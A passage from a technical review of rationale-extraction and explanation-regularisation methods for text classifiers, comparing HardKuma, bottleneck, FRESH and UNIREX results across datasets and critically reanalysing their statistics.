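The inequality compares the best possible predictors. A real network trained on limited data may react to irrelevant text, so removing that text can improve its accuracy. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) added negative sentences such as "The tea looks horrible." to positive beer reviews, and positive sentences to negative reviews. The accuracy of a BERT network that read the full text fell from 93.8% to 59.5%. The accuracy of a select-then-predict model based on the method of Paranjape and colleagues fell only from 93.8% to 88.0%. Even on unaltered reviews, another select-then-predict model, SPECTRA, scored 95.4%, slightly above the full-text network.

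Paranjape and colleagues also trained a predictor only on the passages that people had marked. Its F1 was 91.8 on fact checking, compared with 89.5 for the full text, and 97.0 on film reviews, compared with 91.0. Removing distractions could explain these gains, but so could the way people chose the passages. People who mark a rationale usually know the label and look for passages that support it. In a mixed review labelled "positive", they highlight the praise, which reveals the label. The rationale then depends directly on the label, so the inequality no longer applies, and a selector without access to the label may be unable to match these scores.

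### Reaching a target length with a Lagrange multiplier

With a fixed penalty weight, a researcher finds out how long the rationales are only after training. Bastings and colleagues set the length in advance for HardKuma and let training adjust the weight:

maximise over λ, minimise over the network: classification loss + λ × (expected share selected − target)

The weight λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. If the model selects 50% of the words and the target is 30%, λ rises, which increases the penalty for selecting text. If the model selects 25%, λ falls. It stops changing when the model meets the target. Researchers can control the number of switches between selected and unselected words in the same way.

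The multiplier requires an expected share of selected words that changes smoothly during training. HardKuma provides a formula for the probability that each mask value is exactly 0. If those probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 for three words, the expected number of selected words is 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.2, or 40% of the text. When Bastings and colleagues tried the multiplier on a REINFORCE model, training became unstable and the model sometimes selected every word.

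On film review sentences with five grades of sentiment, HardKuma used about 40% of the words and was right 45.8% of the time, compared with 42.2% for REINFORCE and 47.4% for a network that read every word. The HardKuma paper describes this as reaching full-text performance. That was true on the validation data, but on the test data the gap of 1.6 points is twice the reported spread of the full-text score. On beer ratings, HardKuma's advantage over REINFORCE was greatest for short selections, but the full text still gave the smallest error.

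*An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) reports HardKuma's macro-F1 scores, averaged over five runs, at other rationale lengths.

| Dataset | Share selected | Full text | HardKuma | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 1.9% | 87.4 | 82.0 | 5.4 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 7.4% | 96.0 | 92.4 | 3.6 |
| Music reviews | 18.4% | 67.6 | 66.8 | 0.8 |
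| Pantry product reviews | 18.9% | 67.9 | 66.6 | 1.3 |
| Musical instrument reviews | 19.2% | 67.2 | 66.7 | 0.5 |
| Film review sentences | 56.8% | 81.7 | 77.6 | 4.1 |

The share of words selected does not reliably predict how much accuracy is lost. In the table, classifiers lost more accuracy on film review sentences with over half the words selected than on business reviews with 7% selected, probably because a single sentence repeats less of its evidence than a long review does. Each row is a different task, so the table does not isolate the effect of length.

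### An information bottleneck with a sparse prior

Paranjape and colleagues control length through the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data. The rationale should contain as little information about the text as possible while remaining informative about the label:

minimise I(X, Z) − β × I(Z, Y)

Neither quantity is practical to compute, so they minimise a substitute. The selector gives each sentence j a probability pⱼ of entering the rationale, and the researcher sets a prior π, the share of sentences expected to matter. The training loss is

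classification loss + β × sum over sentences of [pⱼ log(pⱼ ÷ π) + (1 − pⱼ) log((1 − pⱼ) ÷ (1 − π))]

The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far pⱼ is from π. With π = 0.2, it is 0 when pⱼ is 0.2, 0.22 when a sentence is certain to be left out and 1.61 when it is certain to be included. The model therefore learns to include a sentence with confidence only if this lowers the classification loss enough. With π = 0.5, the divergence would be 0.69 in both certain cases, so the penalty would not favour short rationales. The researchers therefore keep π below 0.5 and call it a sparse prior.

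The bottleneck was compared with a penalty that applies only when the selection exceeds the target length. At test time, both models kept exactly the target share of sentences, choosing the highest-ranked ones.

| Dataset | Sentences kept | Full text | Length penalty | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 20% | 89.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 25% | 66.8 | 61.7 | 62.1 |
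| Film reviews | 40% | 91.0 | 81.8 | 84.0 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 20% | 65.6 | 63.7 | 65.2 |
| Clinical trial reports | 20% | 52.1 | 44.7 | 46.3 |

The bottleneck did better on every dataset. Part of its advantage may come from the test procedure, because the length penalty often produced selections well below the target. On the yes-or-no questions, the length penalty selected only 4% of the sentences by itself, compared with 22% for the bottleneck, so the test gave its predictor much longer rationales than it was trained on. The "full text" scores in the last two rows come from shortened documents. The originals exceeded BERT's input limit, so a word-matching step first chose one passage from each, and only about half of the passages chosen from the trial reports contained any evidence that people had marked.

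On fact checking, keeping a fifth of the sentences lowered F1 by 4.8 points. Also training the selector on human rationales for a quarter of the training documents recovered most of that loss, raising F1 to 88.8 at the same length. A fifth of the sentences evidently contains nearly all the necessary evidence, but the selector often missed it without this training. On film reviews, the same training raised F1 only from 84.0 to 85.4.

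The paper also reports F1 on the development data at several rationale lengths. The 45% and 14% lengths come from a version that learned π during training, with a penalty on large values. Without the penalty, the model kept almost all of the text.

| Film reviews: sentences kept | F1 | Fact checking: sentences kept | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 86.5 | 14% | 85.6 |
| 45% | 87.0 | 20% | 85.6 |
| 98% | 91.0 | 96% | 88.5 |
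| 100% (ordinary classifier) | 88.0 | 100% (ordinary classifier) | 90.5 |

Longer rationales generally improved accuracy, but the film reviews show that these comparisons are noisy. The last two rows differ by three points, which the missing 2% of sentences can hardly explain, so a difference of that size elsewhere in the column may not be due to length either.

### Data from another domain

A selector that has learned which phrases matter in restaurant reviews may overlook the important ones in film reviews. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested this by training HardKuma and FRESH on one dataset and applying them to two others without retraining. The table shows the average number of F1 points each method lost relative to a full-text network of the same type. The FRESH figures are for scaled attention, the scorer that usually worked best.

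| Training and test data | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Different datasets, not trained on Yelp | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Different datasets, trained on Yelp | 9.6 | 19.1 |

Except in the models trained on Yelp, selecting rationales lowered scores no more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. The researchers suggest that the Yelp models learned more domain-specific cues because the dataset is very large. HardKuma's score did not differ significantly from the full-text network's in 9 of the 12 pairs of different datasets, and the same was true of FRESH in 5. Each model was run only five times, so the lack of a significant difference does not mean that the scores are equal.

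A small loss also means little if the full-text network performs poorly. When trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, HardKuma scored 47.2, while its full-text counterpart, a recurrent network, scored 41.0 and a full-text BERT network scored 91.0. Including this pair of datasets lowers HardKuma's average loss in the second row from 1.5 to 0.7.

HardKuma's rationale length also depended on its training data. It selected 57% of each film review sentence when trained on such sentences, but 14% when trained on Yelp. A target length set during training may therefore not hold once a classifier is in use.

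Chen and colleagues tested unfamiliar text differently, by inserting a misleading sentence into an otherwise unchanged document. The table compares the full-text network with the bottleneck model by accuracy, or by F1 for the question answering task.

| Task | Full text, before → after | Bottleneck, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 |
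| Question answering (SQuAD) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 |

Inserting a sentence into the input lowered the bottleneck model's score less than the full-text network's on four tasks. Its final score was higher on only three of them, because it started ten points lower on question answering. Selection helps only if the selector leaves out the inserted sentence. On hotel reviews labelled for cleanliness, the selector picked the adjective in the inserted "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean" 98.5% of the time. On beer reviews, it picked "horrible" or "fabulous" in the inserted sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time.

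Chen and colleagues inserted random Wikipedia sentences into the training documents and penalised the selector for choosing them. On fact checking, a misleading sentence then lowered the bottleneck model's accuracy by 0.6 points instead of 5.2, and its accuracy on normal documents hardly changed.

### Plausibility has a separate cost

A classifier can also lose accuracy when training pushes it to rely on words that people find convincing, even if it still reads the whole text. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, measured this cost separately from that of brevity. Their classifiers always predict from the full text, so no evidence is missing. They trained with

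w₁ × classification loss + w₂ × rationale loss, where w₁ + w₂ = 1

The rationale loss compares the classifier's score for the correct label when it sees only the human rationale with its scores for two random selections of words from the same text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the human rationale's share of the exponentiated scores. If the scores are 2 for the human rationale and 1 and 0 for the random selections, the loss is 0.41. Raising the first score to 3 lowers the loss to 0.17. The classifier learns to respond more strongly to the words people marked. Resck and colleagues then computed LIME scores and measured how well these scores ranked the marked words above the others, on a scale from 0 to 100.

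The loss of accuracy was often tiny. On tweets labelled for sentiment, all three types of classifier became slightly more accurate as well as more plausible. On hate speech, a small BERT-type network called DistilBERT lost 0.80 points of accuracy and gained 1.11 points of agreement with people. About half the texts already had perfect agreement and could not improve, while the rest gained 3.3 points. The same training also raised DistilBERT's accuracy on a different collection of hateful tweets, so a loss on familiar data may come with a gain on other data.

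Evidence on newer and larger models is scarce. HardKuma, FRESH and the bottleneck model date from 2019 and 2020, and their accuracy losses may not carry over to current language models. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) still uses BERT-based classifiers to allow comparison with earlier work. It measures conciseness by how strongly attribution scores concentrate on a few tokens. A classifier that reads every word can do well on that measure, so the measure does not show how much accuracy the classifier would lose if it read only part of the text.

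### Choosing a point on the curve

Resck and colleagues trained 30 versions of DistilBERT with different loss weights and plotted each model's accuracy against how well its rationales agreed with people's. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The rest can be discarded, including those trained with almost no weight on the classification loss, which did worse on both measures.

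The choice among the remaining models depends on how much accuracy the user is willing to give up. The table compares the hate speech models that Resck and colleagues selected with the same classifiers trained on labels alone.

| Classifier | w₁ | Change in accuracy | Change in agreement | Accuracy lost per point of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.20 | −0.80 | +1.11 | 0.72 |
| BERT-Mini | 0.29 | −0.84 | +2.46 | 0.34 |
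| Word counts with logistic regression | 0.002 | −9.35 | +6.96 | 1.34 |

A content moderation team that can accept a loss of one point should discard every model that loses more and take the most plausible of the rest. The selected DistilBERT and BERT-Mini models would be eligible, but the word-count model would not, even though it gained the most agreement. For that classifier, the team would have to choose a point on the curve closer to the original model. The last column gives only the average rate of accuracy loss between two points, so the final step along the curve may reduce accuracy much more than the first.

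Researchers should choose a model on development data and then measure it once on test data. Resck and colleagues chose their models by eye from curves of test results, which favours models that did well by luck. On film reviews, accuracy changed by −0.28, +0.28 and +0.56 points for the selected models. If the test set was a fifth of the 1,800 reviews, each change amounts to one or two reviews.

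## Training classifiers to agree with human rationales

Resck and colleagues trained classifiers to respond more strongly to the words people had marked, often with little loss of accuracy. Explanation regularisation has a similar aim but works on attribution scores. During training, the software scores every token, measures how far the scores are from a human rationale and adds that distance to the loss. Researchers hope that the classifier will then rely on the marked words and so do better on unfamiliar texts, where accidental patterns from the training data no longer hold. Several studies report better scores after such training, but they provide much less evidence that the classifier started using different words.

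### The penalty

The training loss is

loss = classification loss + λ × distance(attribution scores, human rationale)

A common distance is the mean absolute error, the average absolute difference between a token's score and its target. Suppose a person marks the first two words of the review "incredibly dull film". The human rationale is then the mask (1, 1, 0). Attention weights add up to 1, so the software divides the mask by the number of marked words to get the target.

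| | incredibly | dull | film | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | – |
| Attention before training | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50) ÷ 3 = 0.33 |
| Attention after training | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10) ÷ 3 = 0.07 |

Let λ be 1, and suppose the probability of the correct label, "negative", falls from 0.90 to 0.85 during the same training. The classification loss rises from 0.11 to 0.16, but the total loss falls from 0.44 to 0.23. Training can therefore reduce the total loss by making the scores more like the human rationale, even if the prediction gets slightly worse.

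Once trained, the classifier reads the whole text and needs no human rationales. Chalkidis and colleagues, by contrast, used silver supervision on human rights cases to train a selector's mask. The attribution method must take little compute, because it runs at every training step, and it must be differentiable. Most studies therefore use attention weights or input × gradient.

### The early evidence for better generalisation

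Joshi, Chan and colleagues made the best-known case for the method in *ER-TEST* (2022). They trained classifiers on single sentences from film reviews, then tested them on full film reviews and on reviews of restaurants and products. They combined three ways of scoring tokens with six distance measures and trained each combination three times. No combination did significantly better than ordinary training on film-review sentences, but some gains on unfamiliar texts looked large. Guiding attention with the mean absolute error raised accuracy on full film reviews from 89.8% to 96.2%. In a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best combination raised F1 on an unfamiliar dataset from 46.2 to 55.3.

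The researchers also used contrast sets, in which people edit a review to change its meaning. A classifier passes only if it labels the original and all its edited versions correctly. The pass rate rose from 73.9% to 81.3% when attention was guided in the same way. This test is more relevant to which words the classifier uses, because the edits change the meaningful words and leave most of the review alone.

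Some of the results are surprising if rationales help because they capture people's reasons. A list of sentiment words, applied mechanically to every review, worked about as well on full film reviews as rationales marked text by text. Joshi and colleagues also found that 30 minutes of marking rationales helped as much, on average, as 24 hours of labelling new texts. By their time estimates, that is 16 rationales against 615 extra labels. On the contrast sets, though, the two were equal because neither had a noticeable effect. The pass rate was 72.2% with rationales, 71.6% with extra labels and 71.8% with no extra annotation.

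Three runs are also very few. Joshi and colleagues give input × gradient with the mean absolute error as an example of a significant improvement on unfamiliar data. Based on their averages and standard deviations, its gains on the three review datasets are only 1.4 to 1.6 standard errors, while the test they describe would need nearly 3 for significance with three runs. The nine-point gain on sentence pairs is firmer, at 2.8 standard errors from more evenly spread runs.

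Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, repeated part of this experiment with 15 runs per setting. They used the same type of network, source of training sentences and distance measure. The table shows the change relative to ordinary training, in points of accuracy for the earlier study and of macro-F1 for the later one. The two measures are close here because the labels are balanced.

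| Guided method and test data | ER-TEST, 3 runs | Ferreira and colleagues, 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, familiar sentences | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Attention, Yelp reviews | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| Attention, full film reviews | +6.3 | +2.1 |
| Input × gradient, familiar sentences | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Input × gradient, Yelp reviews | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Input × gradient, full film reviews | +5.7 | +0.1 |

With more runs, most of the benefit disappeared. The remaining gains are 2.1 points on full film reviews (1.6 standard errors) and 0.7 points on Yelp (2.4 standard errors). Ferreira and colleagues observe that these gains come largely from avoiding bad runs. Some ordinary classifiers learned the training sentences well but generalised poorly, and guiding attention made this less common. The standard deviation on full film reviews fell from 4.4 to 2.4.

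### Checking with scores that training did not target

An improvement on unfamiliar texts does not show that regularised classifiers relied more on the words people had marked. To test this, Ferreira and colleagues measured agreement with human rationales using several attribution methods, only one of which had been used to regularise each classifier.

They used three attribution methods to guide training. Top-layer attention covers only the last layer, while attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, and input × gradient also depends on the whole network. They kept two other methods, ALTI and DecompX, to check the results. Both trace each token's contribution through every layer, but DecompX includes more of the network's components. ALTI and DecompX had the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness on an ordinary classifier, so they are reasonable choices for this check.

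AUC measures agreement as the percentage chance that a randomly chosen marked token scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random scores would give 50, and perfect agreement would give 100. The reference rationales for the training sentences are approximate. An earlier study derived them from people's sentiment ratings of phrases by keeping the smallest phrases that account for a sentence's sentiment.

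The table gives average AUC on development sentences. The DecompX column is for the version that includes the final classification layer.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Attention guided | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| Rollout guided | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
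| Input × gradient guided | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Guiding attention raised attention's agreement with the human rationales from 35.6, which is worse than chance, to 78.6. ALTI's agreement rose only from 59.0 to 64.5, and DecompX's did not change. ALTI's rise may mean little, because its calculation includes the top layer's attention. The pattern was the same on 50 Yelp reviews for which the researchers had prepared rationales, where attention's agreement rose from 51.9 to 69.7 and DecompX's went from 59.5 to 59.1.

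Ferreira and colleagues also compared how each method ranked the tokens in an ordinary classifier and in a regularised one. Their baseline was the disagreement between two ordinary classifiers with different random starting points. For every method except the guided attention itself, the rankings in regularised and ordinary classifiers differed by about as much as the rankings in two ordinary classifiers.

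### How one layer can satisfy the penalty

Each layer mixes information between tokens, so by the top layer the position that started as "judge" may contain a good deal of information about the rest of the paragraph. Top-layer attention measures how much the network draws from each position, whatever information that position now holds.

Suppose that in the Norvian case a lawyer marks only "judge". An ordinary classifier bases its prediction on "Norvia" and attends to that position in the top layer. Under the penalty, training can produce either of two changes:

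- The classifier stops using the country and learns to use the missing judicial review.
- A lower layer copies the information about the country into the position of "judge", and the top layer then attends to "judge".

Both changes satisfy the penalty. With the copying, attention on "judge" can reach 1.0, agreeing perfectly with the lawyer, even though replacing "Norvia" with another country still changes the prediction. The same leak weakens select-then-predict models that apply the mask after mixing information across paragraphs.

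Attention rollout would show the copying because it multiplies the weights along the path. If the position of "judge" takes 80% of its content from "Norvia" in the lower layer, and the top layer takes everything from that position, "Norvia" scores 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8. (The full method also accounts for the part of each encoding that a layer passes on unchanged.) Satisfying a penalty on rollout therefore requires changes in several layers.

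Ferreira and colleagues found evidence of such hiding when they calculated agreement with human rationales layer by layer. Guiding attention affected only the top layer. The lower layers, which do most of the processing, agreed no more than before.

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) applied the penalty to an even smaller part of a network, just one of the 144 attention heads in its BERT network, each of which has its own set of weights. The researchers took their explanations from that head. On English social media posts, the penalty raised the score for matching human passages from 0.019 to 0.537, while macro-F1 stayed about the same.

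They conclude that the method makes explanations more faithful, but their removal scores give mixed support. Sufficiency was −0.013, better than the 0.057 for a BERT classifier whose attention was not supervised. Comprehensiveness was 0.417, slightly worse than that classifier's 0.447. The two classifiers may also differ in the scores they can attain. Guiding other heads, or other layers from the sixth to the eleventh, gave similar results. If almost any head can match human rationales without affecting accuracy, the classification may not depend much on where any one head attends.

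### Forcing a change in reliance

Guiding rollout or input × gradient hardly changed even the guided scores. Ferreira and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the classification loss and the explanation penalty. They had chosen λ from 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 by classification loss, which favoured settings that left the penalty high. For rollout, the remaining distance from human rationales was 0.064, whereas a network trained on the penalty alone reached 0.032. Raising λ as far as 100 closed this gap but increased the classification loss, more for rollout than for top-layer attention.

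The researchers therefore replaced the weighted sum with a constraint:

minimise the classification loss, subject to distance(attribution scores, human rationale) ≤ b

They set b close to the lowest distance a network could reach when trained on the penalty alone. As with the length control in HardKuma, a multiplier adjusts the weight of the penalty during training. They also rejected any version of a network whose distance on development data exceeded its bound by 10% or more. No classifier from the weighted-sum experiments would have passed this test. The table gives AUC for the constrained classifiers.

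| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Attention constrained | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 |
| Rollout constrained | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 |
| Input × gradient constrained | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 |

Constraining attention again did not change the DecompX score. Constraining rollout raised every score, including DecompX by 18 points, and the change appeared in all layers. This is good evidence that the classifier relied more on the marked words after this training. The shift carried over only partly to new material, as the DecompX score rose by 6 points on the Yelp reviews.

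The constrained classifiers that relied more on the marked words were also less accurate. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over 15 runs.

| Training | Familiar sentences | Full film reviews | Yelp | IMDB film reviews | Amazon film and TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention constrained | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout constrained | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
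| Input × gradient constrained | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

Constraining rollout lowered performance by 3.3 points on familiar sentences and by 1.4 to 2.5 points on the other datasets. Constraining input × gradient lowered it by 2.8 points on familiar sentences and by 3.9 to 15.2 points on the others. Training with this second constraint was also hard, and only about one run in three reduced both losses.

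Ferreira and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on marked words does not seem to cause the gains on unfamiliar texts. Two further results support this conclusion. Across individual runs, agreement with human rationales did not predict F1 on unfamiliar texts, whether agreement was measured on the training domain or on the unfamiliar texts.

However, the constraint is a severe test. It requires nearly the closest agreement a network can achieve with a target that gives every marked word the same score and all other words zero. A person who marks "incredibly dull" hardly means that the two words matter equally. The accuracy losses show that training can make a network rely too heavily on the marked words, but a milder shift might still help. The experiments also cover only one network and one task, sentiment classification, although the researchers doubt that other tasks would differ.

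### Gains depend on the task and the network

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested a wider range of tasks in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*. They trained four networks of similar size: BERT, the newer ModernBERT, and two small text-generating models, Pythia and GPT-Neo. They built 14 versions of tasks from six datasets, including classifying sentiment, detecting hate speech, recognising arguments and detecting whether a sentence contains a person's name. They applied the penalty to attention in the last layer and ran each setting three times.

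| Network | Task versions with a higher average F1 | Of these, consistent gains |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 |

A gain counts as consistent if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above zero. Kamp and colleagues urge caution with intervals from three runs. Even if those intervals are reliable, only 10 of the 56 combinations improved consistently.

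The most impressive result was in recognising arguments on topics absent from the training data, where BERT's F1 rose by 14%, from 69.2 to about 79. This nearly closed the gap with its performance on familiar topics. But on the same task, average F1 fell by 7% for Pythia and by 3% for both ModernBERT and GPT-Neo. ModernBERT had the largest relative gain, 22% on hate speech, but this took its F1 from 49.9 to about 61, still below the 66.0 of an ordinary BERT.

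The results therefore don't support a general claim that human rationales improve generalisation. They also don't show that BERT's gain came from relying on the marked words, because a network can satisfy a penalty on last-layer attention without changing much else. Kamp and colleagues made one check of this for BERT and Pythia. If a regularised classifier relied more on the human rationales, those rationales alone should have supported its predictions better, with sufficiency closer to zero. Instead, sufficiency moved further from zero or became more variable.

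### Whether sufficiency predicts a useful rationale

Kamp and colleagues found no reliable evidence for their expectation that rationales with low sufficiency scores would help training most. Such a link would have helped researchers with a limited budget choose in advance which rationales to train on.

Across datasets, BERT showed a correlation in the expected direction (−0.49), but with only six datasets it could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The other networks showed weak correlations or none. Within datasets, the researchers expected classifiers to label a text correctly more often when its rationale had a low score, but they found either no correlation or the opposite one. On the argument task with new topics, the regularised BERT did 62 percentage points better on the tenth of texts with the highest scores than on the tenth with the lowest.

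Kamp and colleagues propose renaming sufficiency "contextual impact" because it measures what the rest of the text adds to the rationale. The formula supports this reading, since the score does not measure how strong the rationale is. A score of 0 can come from probabilities of 0.95 for both the full text and the rationale, or of 0.55 for both.

The within-dataset result is weaker evidence, because part of it follows from arithmetic. Kamp and colleagues calculate sufficiency from the probability of the correct label, whereas DeYoung and colleagues use the predicted label. If the correct label has a probability of 0.95 on the full text and 0.35 on the rationale, the score is 0.60. A score above 0.50 is possible only if the correct label's probability on the full text is also above 0.50, so with two labels the classifier must have been right. By the same arithmetic, a score below −0.50 means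 that it was wrong. Kamp and colleagues report such a threshold for BERT on the argument task. This built-in link could also hide a real tendency for low scores to go with useful rationales.

A low score might not predict a benefit because a classifier that can already recognise the label from the rationale alone may be using those words anyway, in which case the penalty would change little. How annotators' markings are combined may matter more. On hate speech, Kamp and colleagues compared rationales containing every word marked by at least one annotator with rationales containing only the words marked by all of them. The broader rationales led to equal or better results with all four networks.

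### Evidence of a real change

Accuracy on unfamiliar texts does not prove that a classifier uses different words. In experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, accuracy rose slightly when the classifier's reliance on words had hardly changed, and fell when that reliance had clearly changed.

Attribution methods that cover the whole network give better evidence, if the penalty did not use them. Researchers should compare any change with the variation between ordinary runs, as Ferreira and colleagues did. Several methods are better than one, because ALTI and rollout both build on attention weights and may change together.

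Editing the text can show whether a classifier relies on a word, without any attribution method. In the Norvian case, a researcher could replace the country's name, which the lawyer did not mark, and compare the effect on the ordinary and the regularised classifier. If the ordinary classifier's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.35 and the regularised one's only from 0.90 to 0.85, the penalty has reduced reliance on the country. The researcher should also edit the marked words, because a classifier whose output barely changes under any edit would pass the test on the country's name.

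Planting a shortcut in the training texts, as Bastings and colleagues did, would most clearly show whether a penalty for disagreeing with human rationales changes which words a classifier uses. The researcher adds a token that indicates each text's label, leaves it out of the human rationale, and swaps it for the opposite label's token in the test texts. A classifier that has learned to use the marked words should remain accurate on the test texts, while one that has only changed its attention weights should fail much as a classifier trained without the penalty would.

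If a regularised classifier generalises better, another experiment can show whether the gain came from the words people marked. The researcher retrains the classifier with the same number of random words in place of the marked ones. Any gain that remains must have another source, such as the greater consistency between runs that Ferreira and colleagues observed.

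## Training classifiers to score well on faithfulness

Penalising a classifier for disagreeing with human rationales requires people to mark texts, and the classifier can keep the penalty low without relying on the marked words. Some researchers have therefore tried to train for faithfulness directly. They add versions of the removal scores to the training loss, make the classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input, or train it on texts with words missing. None of these techniques needs human rationales, although some studies also use them. The scores usually improve, but it is harder to tell whether the rationales explain the classifier better or the classifier has only learned to react to shortened texts in a way that raises the scores.

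### Adding the removal scores to the loss

Chan and colleagues built sufficiency and comprehensiveness into the training loss of UNIREX, which dates from 2022. An extractor scores every token and keeps the highest-scoring share as the rationale. The classifier then processes the full text, the rationale and the complement, and two penalties compare its classification losses for the correct label:

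sufficiency penalty = max(−m, rationale loss − full-text loss) + m

complement penalty = max(−m, full-text loss − complement loss) + m

The margin m sets the point beyond which further improvement no longer reduces the penalty. In the Norvian example, the classifier gives "violation" a probability of 0.90 on the full text and 0.55 on the complement, so the losses are 0.11 and 0.60. With a margin of 1, the complement penalty is 0.11 − 0.60 + 1 = 0.51. If the full-text probability stays at 0.90, the penalty reaches zero when the complement's probability drops to 0.33.

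Training could lower this penalty by selecting better words, or by keeping the same words and making the classifier less confident when they are removed. UNIREX mostly does the second, because gradients cannot pass through the selection of the top tokens. The two penalties therefore train only the classifier, unless it shares an encoder with the extractor. Post-hoc extraction, by contrast, leaves the classifier unchanged and looks for a rationale that fits it.

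One version uses integrated gradients as the extractor and no human rationales. The table compares it with integrated gradients applied to an ordinary classifier, with results averaged over three runs. The last column gives accuracy for the first and third datasets and macro-F1 for the others.

| Dataset | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Accuracy or F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
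| Film review sentences | 0.258 → 0.171 | 0.119 → 0.292 | 93.8 → 93.0 |
| Full film reviews | 0.219 → 0.122 | 0.134 → 0.505 | 95.3 → 93.3 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.378 → 0.286 | 0.216 → 0.297 | 63.6 → 63.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.222 → −0.071 | 0.162 → 0.505 | 69.8 → 66.2 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.414 → 0.383 | 0.308 → 0.330 | 90.8 → 90.3 |

Both scores improved on every dataset, usually with a small loss of accuracy. (The 66.2 may be a copying error, because the normalised score printed beside it corresponds to about 67.9.)

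However, the ordinary classifier was tested with a weak attribution method. Integrated gradients normally averages about 50 gradients per text, but the researchers used only three because more would have made training too slow. On film review sentences, they also tried 50 with the ordinary classifier. Its comprehensiveness rose from 0.119 to 0.265 and its sufficiency improved from 0.258 to 0.199, which were over four fifths and two thirds of UNIREX's respective gains. Using 50 gradients took 12 times as long per text, but it required no retraining and did not reduce accuracy.

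### Separating the penalties from human supervision

Chan and colleagues also trained classifiers around other choices of words, again on film review sentences. The last row shows the ordinary classifier with three-step integrated gradients.

| Words treated as the rationale in training | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring by integrated gradients | 0.171 | 0.292 |
| Marked by people | 0.249 | 0.232 |
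| Not marked by people | 0.357 | 0.242 |
| Random | 0.327 | 0.171 |
| No faithfulness penalties | 0.258 | 0.119 |

Integrated gradients did best on both scores, which the researchers attribute to its access to the classifier's parameters and outputs. But after this training, the words people had not marked scored as high on comprehensiveness as the words they had marked, and random words scored 0.171, higher than integrated gradients had scored on the ordinary classifier. Part of that 0.171 may reflect how this kind of classifier reacts to the removal of any words. The paper gives no score for random words without the penalties, so this can't be ruled out. Sufficiency distinguished good choices of words from bad ones much better than comprehensiveness did.

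Other versions of UNIREX use a separate network as the extractor and train it on human rationales. Human supervision alone gave a sufficiency of 0.255 and a comprehensiveness of 0.142 on film review sentences, close to the ordinary classifier's scores. Adding the faithfulness penalties lowered sufficiency to 0.167 and raised comprehensiveness to 0.319. The penalties improved both scores on all five datasets and lowered accuracy or F1 by 0.3 to 2.4 points.

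UNIREX's best-known result is an average improvement of 32.9% over competing methods, on a score that combines faithfulness with plausibility and accuracy. To compute this score, the paper rescales each measure so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averages the three groups. Among methods that don't use human rationales, UNIREX's advantage over the strongest competitor was only 9.2%.

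In an ablation with a shared encoder and constant human supervision, each penalty mainly improved its own score. The complement penalty alone gave a comprehensiveness of 0.350 and a sufficiency of 0.310, while the sufficiency penalty alone gave 0.166 and 0.152. Using both gave 0.302 and 0.113, so adding the complement penalty to the sufficiency penalty also improved sufficiency.

A transfer experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers trained a classifier on the sentiment of film review sentences, using both penalties and human rationales, and applied it to hate speech without retraining. Its F1 was only 10.4, but its sufficiency was 0.115, better than the 0.167 on film reviews. They conclude that faithfulness carries over to tasks the classifier cannot perform. This is possible, since a rationale can faithfully explain a wrong decision, but a classifier that had learned to stay confident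 on fragments of any text would produce the same result.

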